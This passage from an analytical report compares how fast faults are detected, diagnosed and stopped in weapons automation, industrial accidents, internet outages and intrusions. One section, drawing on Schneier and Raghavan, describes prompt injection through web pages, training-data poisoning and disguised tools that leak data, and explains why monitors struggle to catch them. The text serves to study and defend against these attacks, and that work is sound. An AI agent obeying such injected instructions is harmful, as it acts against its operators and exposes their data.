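Armies may automate even if they would rather not. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how his country would respond to competitors whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre fears an arms race in speed and wants people to keep control of escalation.

Johnson thinks the enthusiasm for speed is a mistake. War keeps producing situations unlike a machine's training data, so a machine with a poor orientation will reach the wrong answer sooner. He also cites research showing that people under time pressure defer more to a machine's judgement. An officer who approves every strike may then be in the loop without really deciding anything. Johnson concludes that automation makes human involvement more important.

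Scharre's example of what a person can contribute is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov had little time, but he knew that the system was new, he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and the radar stations he called had detected nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. He contributed orientation, in Boyd's sense. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, objects that current language models also seem able to reason about why a country would launch only five missiles. Johnson wrote in 2022, before such models were in wide use, and his argument weakens to the extent that she is right.

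### AI agents and hostile input

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) applies the loop to AI agents, which repeatedly observe, choose a step, take it and look at the result. An attacker can get inside this loop by supplying what the agent observes, rather than by acting faster as a pilot did. For example, a web page may contain instructions that the agent mistakes for its operator's. This attack, called *prompt injection*, works because a language model processes trusted commands and untrusted text in the same way.

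Attackers can also corrupt the other steps. They can poison the training data that shapes the agent's orientation months before anyone uses the agent, tamper with later training to change its decisions, or disguise a tool so that an apparently routine database query sends the data to them. Speed doesn't prevent these attacks, and it can make them worse by leaving less time to check. Schneier and Raghavan describe a trilemma in which an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A fast, smart agent cannot verify its inputs, a smart and secure one checks everything slowly, and a fast and secure one has limited abilities.

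Such attacks take overseers longer to detect and make the agent harder to halt. Schneier and Raghavan argue that nobody can distinguish the attack from normal operation, because the agent normally follows instructions. If so, each observation carries almost no information in Lorden's sense, and even an instant reaction to the alarm would come late. The harmful instruction can also stay in the agent's stored history, survive in a summary of the conversation and spread to other agents. The harm may therefore resume if the operator restarts the agent with its memory intact, but wiping the memory also erases the context of the agent's work.

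Their essay offers reasoning and examples but no measurements, and one of its claims seems too strong. They say that AI cannot do the checking because the checker has the same weakness as the agent. This is a serious problem when the checker is a second language model reading the same web page, but a payment limit works the same way whatever the page contains.

### Limits set in advance

A payment limit also weakens the tempo argument, because it caps the harm however slowly people react. Scharre calls the harm that a system can do before anyone corrects it its *damage potential*. For a weapon, this depends on the hazard of each action, the speed of the actions, the delay before correction and the amount of ammunition. Since identical weapons are likely to share a flaw, he adds up the damage potential of all of them. Leaving out geographic reach, which he also lists, a rough formula is

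damage = *d* × min(*rT*, *m*) × *n*,

where *d* is the harm per action, *r* the number of actions per second, *T* the delay in seconds, *m* the most actions that one copy can take and *n* the number of copies.

If a faulty AI agent pays out a $50 refund every second for ten minutes, the company loses $30,000. With a limit of 100 refunds a day, it loses at most $5,000 that day, even if nobody notices until midnight. If the company runs 20 copies with separate limits, it can lose $100,000, so it should set one limit for all of them together.

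The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes similar automatic safeguards for war, which would restrict AI systems once the intensity of a conflict passes a preset threshold. Scharre's objection that war has no timeout applies where no one can halt both sides. An exchange can halt all its traders at once, but an army can halt only its own machines and is exposed if the enemy's keep going. A company can halt all its own agents, so a flash war is a poor model for a faulty customer-service agent. It is a better model for security software fighting an automated attack, because switching off the software does not stop the attacker.

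People can then supervise at a slower pace than the machine. In a passage Johnson quotes, Boyd wrote that higher levels of an organisation have longer cycles, and that the faster rhythm of the lower levels must work within the slower rhythm of the higher ones. Scharre imagines commanders as coaches on the sidelines who adjust general guidance without controlling each move. Johnson warns, however, that small tactical decisions can have strategic effects. An agent may stay within every limit and still do serious harm through many small steps before its supervisors next review its work. A limit also covers only what its designers thought to count, so a cap on refunds does not prevent dangerous advice.

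### Fast steps and slow harm

A system that acts quickly can still take a long time to cause harm. Scharre separates a task's hazard from its speed, contrasting a self-driving car with a toaster, which can do little damage however fast it fails. A coding agent might write a faulty program in two minutes, but if the company releases software only on Thursdays, reviewers may have days to find the fault. A recommendation system chooses each item in milliseconds but may take months to change what people read.

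When harm builds up slowly, people have time to act but may not notice that they need to. Such harm tends to change the data only slightly, so the monitor may take a long time to raise the alarm, and reacting faster after that would save little.

The tempo argument is strongest where a single fast step does serious, irreversible harm, as with a missile launch, a large payment or the deletion of a customer's records. Holding those steps for review answers the argument, unless the delay is dangerous, as it is for a ship under missile attack.

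### Automating the overseer

An automatic overseer could stop the agent as soon as the alarm sounds. For the agent that takes a hundred actions a second, this would prevent the 1,800 mistakes it makes during the ten-minute human response. People still have to choose what to monitor, set the threshold and test the stop, but they do this before the incident, when delay does less harm. The automatic overseer may miss a kind of failure that nobody anticipated. Somebody then has to discover the failure, work out why the overseer missed it and change the rule while the harm continues.

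A faster agent also sets off false alarms more often. At one false alarm per million checks, the monitor wrongly stops the slow agent about every 11.6 days and the fast one nearly nine times a day. To match the slow agent's rate, the operator has to make false alarms on the fast one a hundred times rarer per check. By Lorden's formula, detecting a real fault then takes about 350 more checks, or 3.5 seconds, during which the fast agent makes about ten more mistakes.

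That drawback is small only if the monitor can measure a difference between a real fault and normal work. With prompt injection there may be hardly any. Schneier and Raghavan compare the problem to an immune system that cannot recognise more invaders without attacking some of the body's own cells. On their account, a filter that blocks more malicious instructions will also block more legitimate ones, and the agent will stop more often when nothing is wrong.

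Attackers who learn what triggers the automatic stop can set it off on purpose and take the service down without breaking into it. An outage is usually less dangerous than the escalation Scharre fears, because an overseer that can only switch off its own system cannot strike back at anyone. It is more serious if patients rely on the service for medical advice, and the operator then needs a substitute ready before allowing software to stop the service.

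## Accident investigations: Three Mile Island, the Marshall pipeline, Uber in Tempe and Knight Capital

Official investigators have reconstructed some accidents closely enough to time the stages. The four cases involve a nuclear reactor, an oil pipeline, a self-driving car and a program that sends share orders to the market. All four systems ran largely automatically under human supervision. The shortest accident lasted less than six seconds and the longest more than 17 hours.

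### Two control rooms that explained their alarms away

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let steam and water out. Within eight seconds, control rods had dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. Five seconds later the valve should have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water drained out through it. Losing that water endangered the plant even though the reaction had stopped, because radioactive material left over from the reaction went on producing about 6% as much heat as before.

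The staff at Three Mile Island knew at once that something was wrong, since more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. But a valve that should have closed stayed open for over two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that a light on the control panel had misled the operators. When it went out, they assumed the valve had closed, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close. The temperature in the drain pipe also reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But the pipe normally ran hot because of a slight leak, and the shift supervisor expected it to take a while to cool.

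The operators also made the accident worse because they misread the plant's condition. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and poured in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The water level was rising in the tank that regulates the system's pressure, so the operators believed that the reactor had plenty, but steam bubbles were soon forming in the reactor and pushing its water into that tank. They had been trained not to let the system fill completely, so within a few minutes they shut down one pump and cut the flow below 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

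At about 6:00 a.m. the reactor manufacturer's representative asked on a conference call whether anyone had closed the block valve, a backup on the same line. The operators closed it at 6:22. Nobody has established whether his question prompted them. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, and also that the crew could think of nothing else to do. If they closed it because they had no other ideas, they stopped the leak without diagnosing it.

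The core damage continued after the operators closed the block valve and stopped the leak. They did not turn the emergency pumps back up for nearly an hour, and then ran them for only 18 minutes. They restored a lasting flow at 8:26, but the water did not cover the core until about 10:30. An hour later they reopened the block valve to lower the pressure, and the core became uncovered again.

The oil spill at Marshall, Michigan, lasted much longer. A pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured there at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what followed. Three alarms reached the control centre in Edmonton almost simultaneously. By 6:03 the operator also had a severe leak alarm from software that compares the oil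 entering the line with the oil leaving it. At 6:05 the software's analyst attributed the alarm to *column separation*, a bubble of vapour in a pipe that is not completely full. The alarm then cleared, as such alarms do once the oil stops flowing, and the staff stopped worrying.

Column separation was a convenient explanation because staff could attribute it to the shutdown, but the land around Marshall is fairly flat, and bubbles usually form where a pipe changes height. Nobody told the next shift's leader about the alarm when that shift took over in the evening, and Enbridge did not require a written handover.

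The new shift restarted the Marshall pipeline at 4:04 a.m. Pumping in more oil clears a bubble, but it makes a ruptured line spill more. The operator was soon pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour, while the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. He told a colleague there that either the line had drained or it was leaking. The shift leader stopped the line at 5:03. The supervisor on call considered the same two explanations and told the staff to try again, and they pumped from 7:20 to 7:52. The operator said as his shift ended that something about the situation felt wrong.

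At 10:16 a colleague on the third shift asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager thought this was unnecessary because someone would have smelled the oil and phoned if the pipe had ruptured. Residents had been phoning the emergency services since 9:25 the previous evening, but firefighters could not find the source of the smell and none of this had reached the control centre. The manager agreed to a third start. At 11:17 a worker from a local gas utility reported oil in a creek by phone, and by 11:18 the staff had closed the valves on either side of the rupture.

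The NTSB wrote that the Marshall spill went "undetected" for over 17 hours. In this report's terms, detection took seconds and diagnosis took 17 hours and 19 minutes. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Inside Climate News reported in *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* that 16 high-priority alarms sounded in the control room during the spill, so better leak sensors would have done little to help.

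Enbridge already required staff to shut the line down if they could not clear a column separation within ten minutes, whatever they thought the cause was. The company adopted this rule after a rupture at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, in 1991, when, according to The Tyee (2012), pumping also went on for over an hour. In 2010 one operator showed the shift leader a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the line first. He estimated that this would take 20 minutes, but the pumps ran for 59. A time limit gives little protection against a wrong diagnosis if staff can extend it whenever they have an explanation. The two starts accounted for 81% of the oil spilled. If both had ended after ten minutes, at the same average flow, about 150,000 gallons would have gone into the broken pipe instead of 683,000.

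### A car and a trading program

People in the two control rooms had time to ask colleagues for advice. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Lidar, listed in the table, measures distance with laser light.

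| Seconds before impact | What the car's software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her and classified her as a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar classified her as an unknown object, standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, standing still |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
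| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognised an emergency; a one-second wait began |
| 0.2 | The wait ended; the software sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The human operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The Uber car's sensors never lost the pedestrian, but each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions and so could not determine that she was crossing the road. A CUSUM monitor that reset its score to zero whenever it changed its diagnosis of the fault type would have the same weakness. Diagnosis took 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact.

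The one-second wait belongs to the decision stage. Uber called it *action suppression* and introduced it because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. During the wait, the software checked whether the hazard was real and the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her when the wait began. Afterward, the car would brake as hard as the software allowed only if that could still prevent the collision.

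A rough calculation shows that the software's slow diagnosis contributed more to the crash than its deliberate one-second wait before braking. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, and the software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before reaching the pedestrian. With the wait included, the software had to recognise the emergency about 3.2 seconds before impact, but it did so only 1.2 seconds before. Without the wait, the car would still have started braking about a second too late to stop, and would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39.

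Uber expected the person behind the wheel to make up for such failures. Phone records show that she was streaming a television programme, and she looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also made the job harder. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019), and Volvo's own emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving.

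Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If Uber's estimate is right, diagnosis would have taken less than 1.6 seconds.

The failure at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lasted about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described it in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server the switch still started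 that function. The function could no longer detect when an order had been filled, because in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked this and had not retested the function.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders for shares it had already bought or sold. Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million, about $10 million per minute of trading.

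Knight had a chance to prevent this, because from 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with an error message that named the old function. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one account, but that account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. Technicians then searched for the fault while the server kept trading.

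In one attempt, Knight's technicians rolled back the update by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and those servers began to run the old function too. A rollback helps only if the earlier version is sound, and at Knight the earlier version contained the fault. Disconnecting the order system from the market would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when technicians should do this.

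Knight also had no automatic limit to make the decision for its staff. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together. At the average rate those positions grew, the faulty trades alone would have used up the limit in under a second.

### The longest stage

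| Accident | Clock starts | Detection | Diagnosis | Decision and actuation | A stop that needed no diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Valve fails to close | Seconds | About 2 h 20 min, including the decision to close the block valve | Leak ends at 6:22 a.m.; core covered about four hours later | Leave the emergency pumps running |
| Marshall | Pipe ruptures | Seconds | 17 h 19 min | About 1 min | Leave the line shut |
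| Tempe | Sensors first register the pedestrian | Immediate | 4.4 s | 1.0 s wait; slowdown barely begun at impact | Brake for any object close to the car's path |
| Knight Capital | Market opens | Probably minutes | Most of 45 min, probably | Included in the 45 min | Disconnect the order system |

Diagnosis was the longest of the four stages in three of the accidents and probably in the fourth. At Marshall it took 99.9% of the total time. Mistaken diagnoses also made three of the accidents worse. Operators trying to fix problems that did not exist cut off water that the reactor needed at Three Mile Island, pumped oil into a broken pipe at Marshall, and spread faulty code to seven more servers at Knight Capital.

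None of the stops in the last column required anyone to know the cause, and at Three Mile Island and Marshall the right measure was already in place before the staff undid it. Each stop had a drawback. The reactor operators feared damage from an overfilled cooling system, a car that brakes for every unidentified object is unpleasant and perhaps dangerous to drive behind, and disconnecting Knight's router would have delayed its customers' orders. At Marshall the drawback looks small. The clean-up had cost more than $767 million by 2012, so avoiding even a 1% chance of such a spill was worth nearly $8 million, far more than it would have cost to send someone to look at the pipe. The staff did not know how large the spill would be, but they knew that several hundred thousand gallons had not reached the far end.

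The Marshall pipeline's control room assumed that a bubble was to blame unless a leak was proven, so it restarted the line each time without confirming that explanation. A pause by default would have kept the line shut until somebody had ruled out a rupture. An operator who sees an AI agent behave oddly may likewise assume a harmless cause, such as a bad test or a logging error, and more alarms will not help if that cause could explain them too.

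### What the reports cannot show

Investigators usually spend months or years on an accident only if it did serious damage. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also interfered with the emergency water supply, but the block valve was shut after about 20 minutes and nothing serious followed. The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both looked into it, but neither told other plants what operators should do. The incident is now known mainly as a missed warning before Three Mile Island.

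Major accident reports over-represent both slow responses and unlucky circumstances, and four cases are too few to separate the two. Suppose operators find a stuck-open valve in 20 minutes on 95 occasions and in 140 minutes on five. The average is 26 minutes, but if only the five slow cases lead to major reports, anyone relying on those reports will think it takes 140. Circumstances also affect how serious an incident becomes. Davis-Besse was running at 9% of full power and Three Mile Island at 97%. Before the 1979 accident, an engineer at the manufacturer wrote that the Davis-Besse fault might well have uncovered the core at full power.

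These four accidents are also famous partly because the staff had the evidence in front of them throughout. Accidents that nobody could have noticed make less striking stories, so a collection of well-known cases probably understates how often detection is the slow stage.

Hindsight also affects the timings, because investigators read the alarms already knowing what caused them. The operators at Three Mile Island could not suppress the unimportant alarms, and the printer that listed them jammed and fell more than an hour behind. Much of the later record came from a data recorder that the manufacturer had installed for the plant's start-up and never removed, so the operators did not have the exact sequence that makes them look slow. Whether the analyst at Marshall was careless at 6:05 p.m. depends on how often a bubble had really caused that alarm. If it had done so 99 times in 100, his first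 reading was reasonable, and the serious mistakes came the next morning, when the oil did not arrive.

The moment of onset is also partly a choice. Knight's clock starts at 9:30 here because the harmful trades began then. If it started at 8:01, when the first e-mail went out, the episode would have lasted 134 minutes, and the 89 minutes before the market opened would make detection the longest stage. It could also start on the day the technician missed a server, or in 2005, when Knight moved the counter. Marshall's onset could be moved back too, because after a 2005 inspection and its own assessment, the company left six crack-like defects unrepaired in the pipe that later broke. With hindsight, people can nearly always find an earlier point at which somebody might have prevented an accident, and each earlier starting point adds time to detection.

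The purpose of an investigation also determines what it records. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, traced the control room's handling of the Marshall rupture almost minute by minute to explain how the staff went wrong. The SEC was enforcing a rule on brokers' risk controls. Its settlement order, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes the missing controls in detail but gives no times for what the technicians did after the market opened. Readers therefore cannot work out when the technicians first suspected the order system, or how long anyone hesitated before cutting it off.

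## Outage and intrusion records: what mean times to detect and repair show

Major accidents are rare, but engineers at large internet companies deal with failures every week. One company in Davidovič's study of incident statistics had 609 incidents in 2019, according to slides from a USENIX conference talk. Site reliability engineers use such records to set time limits for responses, and security firms publish similar figures for break-ins.

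### The downtime formula

Treynor and colleagues define the availability of a service as

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR),

where MTTF, the mean time to failure, is how long the service runs on average before it breaks, and MTTR is the average length of an outage. A service that runs for 999 hours and then fails for one is 99.9% available. When outages are short compared with the time between them, the downtime in a year is roughly

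downtime = *f* × *s* × (*D* + *R*),

where *f* is the number of outages a year, *s* the share of the service that an average outage affects, *D* the time to detect it and *R* the time from detection to recovery. Three complete outages of 20 minutes each add up to 60 minutes, which already exceeds the 53 minutes a year that 99.99% availability allows.

*R* covers diagnosis, decision and actuation. Besides shortening *D* or *R*, teams can make outages rarer or smaller, which allows more time for each one. The 17-minute allowance in Treynor and colleagues' example assumes one complete outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of the service, which together count as 1.6 complete outages. If engineers could confine all four to a fifth of the service, they would count as 0.8 of a complete outage, and each could last 34 minutes.

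To confine outages, engineers divide a service into separate parts and change one part at a time. An AI company can likewise release a new model to 5% of its users first. This greatly limits the harm once someone notices a fault, because only 5% of users are exposed while staff diagnose and stop it. But it may not help with detection at all, because a monitor covering a twentieth of the traffic takes 20 times as long to collect the same evidence. Users would then receive as many wrong answers before the alarm as they would in a full release.

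Treynor and colleagues also use the downtime allowance to decide in advance when a team must stop releasing changes. A team that has used up its allowance releases only urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the downtime until it has earned some of the allowance back. Developers who want to release and engineers who want stability then have less to argue about after each outage.

The formula also shows why engineers try to end an outage before they diagnose it. Downtime stops accumulating when the service recovers, even if nobody knows the cause. Treynor and colleagues advise teams to always have a remedy that needs no deep investigation, because the cause is hard to find in a system with many layers of interdependent parts. They also recommend practicing it regularly.

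### Three outages

On 12 June 2025 Google's engineers took ten minutes to find the cause of a worldwide outage and another thirty to switch off the faulty code. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a page on an outage-tracking website, reproduces Google's incident report. Two weeks before the outage, engineers had added a check on customers' usage quotas. They released it region by region, but only a certain kind of policy change triggered the faulty part, so the gradual release did not expose it. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time an automated update added a policy with blank fields. Copies reached every region within seconds, and the program that approves customers' requests began to crash worldwide.

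Google's reliability team was working on the incident within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. The new code included an off switch, which Google calls a red button, but the switch was ready only after 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40. Detection took at most 5% of those 40 minutes, diagnosis about 20%, and putting the switch in place about 75%.

Some regions stayed down after the switch was in place. In the largest ones, the crashed programs all restarted together and overloaded the database they read from. Engineers had to slow the restarts, and the region in Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

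Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of many websites and filters out attacks, had much more trouble with diagnosis. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused the database to list many entries twice in a file used by Cloudflare's bot-detection software. The file grew too large for the software, which crashed, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. Cloudflare (2025) puts the start of the trouble at 11:20 in the text of its postmortem and at 11:28 in the timeline. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers started investigating a minute later.

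Cloudflare's staff did not identify the file as the trigger until 13:37. The database was halfway through an update and wrote a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Internal faults rarely behave like that. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also happened to go down. Staff knew of a recent series of very large attacks, and some concluded that an attacker was targeting both the network and the status page. As at Marshall, this explanation fitted the symptoms but was wrong.

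The engineers reduced the harm before they knew the cause. At 13:05 they switched two of the affected products to an older version of Cloudflare's core software. The older version also mishandled the file, but with milder effects, and the error rate dropped. After 13:37 several groups worked on different repairs, and restoring an earlier copy of the file proved the quickest. They finished testing it at 14:24 and had it running worldwide by 14:30. Counting from 11:28, detection took 3 minutes, diagnosis 2 hours and 6 minutes (69% of the total), and the remedy 53 minutes.

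Cloudflare could send out a good file in six minutes because it distributes these files fast, to keep up with new kinds of bots. The same fast distribution had sent the bad file to every machine. Google had the same problem with its policy data and has promised to release such data in stages, with time to check it along the way. Cloudflare plans to add more switches that can turn off a single feature everywhere.

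Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 was slow to end for a different reason. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure spare capacity disconnected the whole backbone, the network that links Facebook's data centres, according to the company's postmortem as quoted on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2021). A Facebook tool should have blocked the command, but BTW Media reports that a bug prevented this. The servers that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook were still running but automatically withdrew from the internet when the backbone went down.

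Facebook (2021) reports that engineers could not reach the data centres over the network, and that the loss of the address servers had broken many of the internal tools they would normally use to investigate. The separate emergency access route was down too, so Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. One NANOG subscriber wondered whether the emergency route had also depended on the address servers. According to Plushcap, the sites were unreachable from about 15:51 to 21:20 UTC, roughly five and a half hours. Facebook wrote this postmortem itself, but outsiders could check part of it. ThousandEyes, which measures networks from outside, also found that errors had begun worldwide before the address servers disappeared.

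All three outages disabled tools that people needed to respond to them. Google's first public notice came about an hour late because the outage had taken down its status page, and some customers lost the monitoring they ran on Google's cloud. Most of Cloudflare's customers could not log in to the control panel where they might have changed their settings. A company runs the same risk if it sends its shutdown command through the network or login system that its AI agents use, and the risk is greater if the agents have permission to change that network or login system.

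An outage is easier to detect than many AI failures because software can count the errors. On 27 February 2026 Google changed the settings of a safety filter that serves all its Gemini models. The filter became overloaded, and customers received error messages instead of answers. An automated alarm went off 17 minutes after the errors began, and service fully recovered, after a rollback, at 1 hour and 58 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026). If the filter had let answers through unchecked, users could have received dangerous ones without any errors to set off the alarm.

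A check *fails open* if it lets requests through when it breaks, and *fails closed* if it blocks them. After the June outage, Google decided that its quota check should fail open. That seems right, because letting requests through without a quota check does little damage. A safety filter should probably fail closed, because blocking requests prevents harm and makes the failure easier to notice.

### What an average hides

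The length of an outage depends on which event marks its end. Google's outage of June 2025 lasted 40 minutes if it ended when the switch was in place, and 2 hours and 40 minutes if it ended when the last region recovered. Google put it at 3 hours in its first summary. Pingoru counted 7 hours and 27 minutes because it measured until the last product recovered.

Outage durations also vary widely within one company. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, which it says lasted about 25 minutes. The average of that and the 3 hours and 2 minutes in November is about 1 hour and 44 minutes, which describes neither. Averages can also mislead for individual stages. Diagnosis took about 8 minutes at Google and 126 at Cloudflare. Google would have gained much more from a faster off switch than from faster diagnosis, but someone who saw only the 67-minute average might conclude that both companies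 should work on diagnosis.

Davidovič concludes that averages are a poor guide to improvement. He tested them with a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer repeats a random experiment many times. He drew pairs of samples from real incident records, shortened every incident in one sample of each pair by a fixed percentage, and checked how often comparing their averages revealed the improvement. The USENIX slides show that the records came from three companies, with 350, 798 and 2,186 incidents.

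A rough calculation with invented figures shows why averages are a poor way to detect improvement. Suppose that half of a company's incidents last less than two hours, one in six lasts more than nine, and the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. The average is then about six hours, although more than three quarters of the incidents are shorter than that. Suppose also that a new tool shortens every incident by 10%. If the company has 100 incidents a year, its average will still rise the following year about 40% of the time, because a few very long incidents strongly affect it. To have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement with the usual statistical test, the company would need about 12,000 incidents before the change and 12,000 after it. The busiest of the three companies Davidovič studied would take about 20 years to collect 12,000 at its 2019 rate.

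In *Measuring Incident Duration*, jabenninghoff, who works with cybersecurity incident data, argues for asking how large a sample is needed to detect a given change instead of giving up on such measurements. In the invented example, if the tool halved every duration, about 330 incidents on each side would be enough to detect the change, or about 75 if the analyst compared the logarithms of the durations, which gives extreme cases less weight. Records of a few dozen incidents can therefore reveal a very large improvement but not a modest one.

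The reliability company Verica reached a conclusion similar to Davidovič's from public incident reports collected in its Verica Open Incident Database (VOID). The 2021 edition of its study covered 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, dating back to 2008, according to ITOps Times. InfoQ reports that 53% of the incidents were over within two hours, as far as outsiders could tell, and that the long tail of slow ones made the mean misleading. The 2022 edition covered nearly 10,000 incidents, according to a Verica press release. The database includes only incidents that companies chose to make public, and Verica sells tools for testing reliability, so it has some interest in persuading engineers that the usual measure is inadequate.

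Courtney Nash, who presented the VOID findings, told Dark Reading that MTTR can cause either false confidence or needless worry. Factories originally used it to track repairs to physical parts, which wear out fairly regularly. Software fails less regularly, and Nash notes in her USENIX slides that two incidents of the same length can differ greatly in how much they surprise the people handling them. De Vesine and Luck, engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, add that judging reliability programmes by MTTR creates bad incentives. For example, a team could lower its average by recording more trivial incidents that end within minutes. A law that required AI companies to report an average time to stop a faulty system might create the same incentive.

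### Intruders who try not to be found

An intruder in a computer network resembles an AI agent acting out of bounds more closely than an outage does, because the intruder's actions are themselves the harm and are often hidden. Security firms measure the detection stage from the break-in to its discovery and call it *dwell time*. The median was 14 days for intrusions investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before, according to the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a security consultancy owned by Google. The median in 2015 was 146 days, according to Fixed Intel.

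A median is less sensitive than a mean to a few very long cases, but it still changes with the mixture of cases. Intrusions by espionage groups and by North Koreans who take remote IT jobs to gain access both had a median dwell time of 122 days, and Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median largely to them. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups it tracked in 2025, up from 8% in 2024. The overall median could therefore have risen even if defenders were no slower to find any particular kind of intruder.

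The long-term fall in median dwell time may also be partly due to attackers revealing themselves. In 2025, companies discovered the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, the attackers announced themselves 44% of the time. Each announcement ends the dwell time without any effort by the defender, so if ransomware became more common after 2015, the median would have dropped somewhat even without better monitoring. But the share of intrusions that companies discovered themselves was up from 43% in 2024, which looks like a real improvement.

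Figures for intrusion detection times leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered yet, so they understate how long intruders go unnoticed. The same will be true of any database that records AI incidents only after someone notices them.

Slow detection makes diagnosis harder. Intruders who used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM stayed in companies' networks for 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so by the time they found the intruder, the record of how the break-in happened was gone. A company that keeps an AI agent's activity logs for one month will have the same problem with a fault it discovers after two months.

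Criminals often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another carrying out the main attack. The median time before the second group had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, urges companies to match the speed of their attackers and to treat minor alerts as critical. But the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the 22 seconds is the time until the second group can act. It may not use the tools until much later, so a defender often has more than 22 seconds. Treating every minor alert as critical also has a drawback, since most of them may be false or harmless.

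The security firm CrowdStrike measures a different interval, *breakout time*, which runs from an intruder's first foothold until the intruder moves on to other machines. It has promoted a target called 1-10-60, under which a company detects an intrusion within one minute, investigates it within ten and contains it within sixty. Like Google's 2, 5 and 10 minutes, the target sets explicit time limits for the stages, and it is useful only if intruders usually need longer than those limits to spread. CrowdStrike and Mandiant both sell protection against intruders, so both gain if customers believe attackers are fast and hard to find.

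If the three limits apply one after another, the response takes 71 minutes, and detection accounts for little more than 1% of that time. A company that met the limits for investigation and containment but took 14 days to notice the intruder, the median Mandiant reports, would spend more than 99% of the total on detection.

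## Experiments on people who must notice a fault and take over

In these experiments the researchers plant the fault themselves, so they know when it began and can time whatever follows. A company that discovers an intruder, by contrast, has to work out afterwards when the break-in happened. Researchers have run such experiments with drivers, radar watchers, plant operators and, more recently, programmers who supervise AI agents. Participants usually expect something to go wrong, which people at work mostly do not.

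### Taking the wheel

When a partly automated car meets a situation it cannot handle, it gives control back to the driver, often with a sound or message called a *take-over request*. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Take-over time runs from the request, or from a visible hazard if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. A car at 70 mph covers 85 metres in that time.

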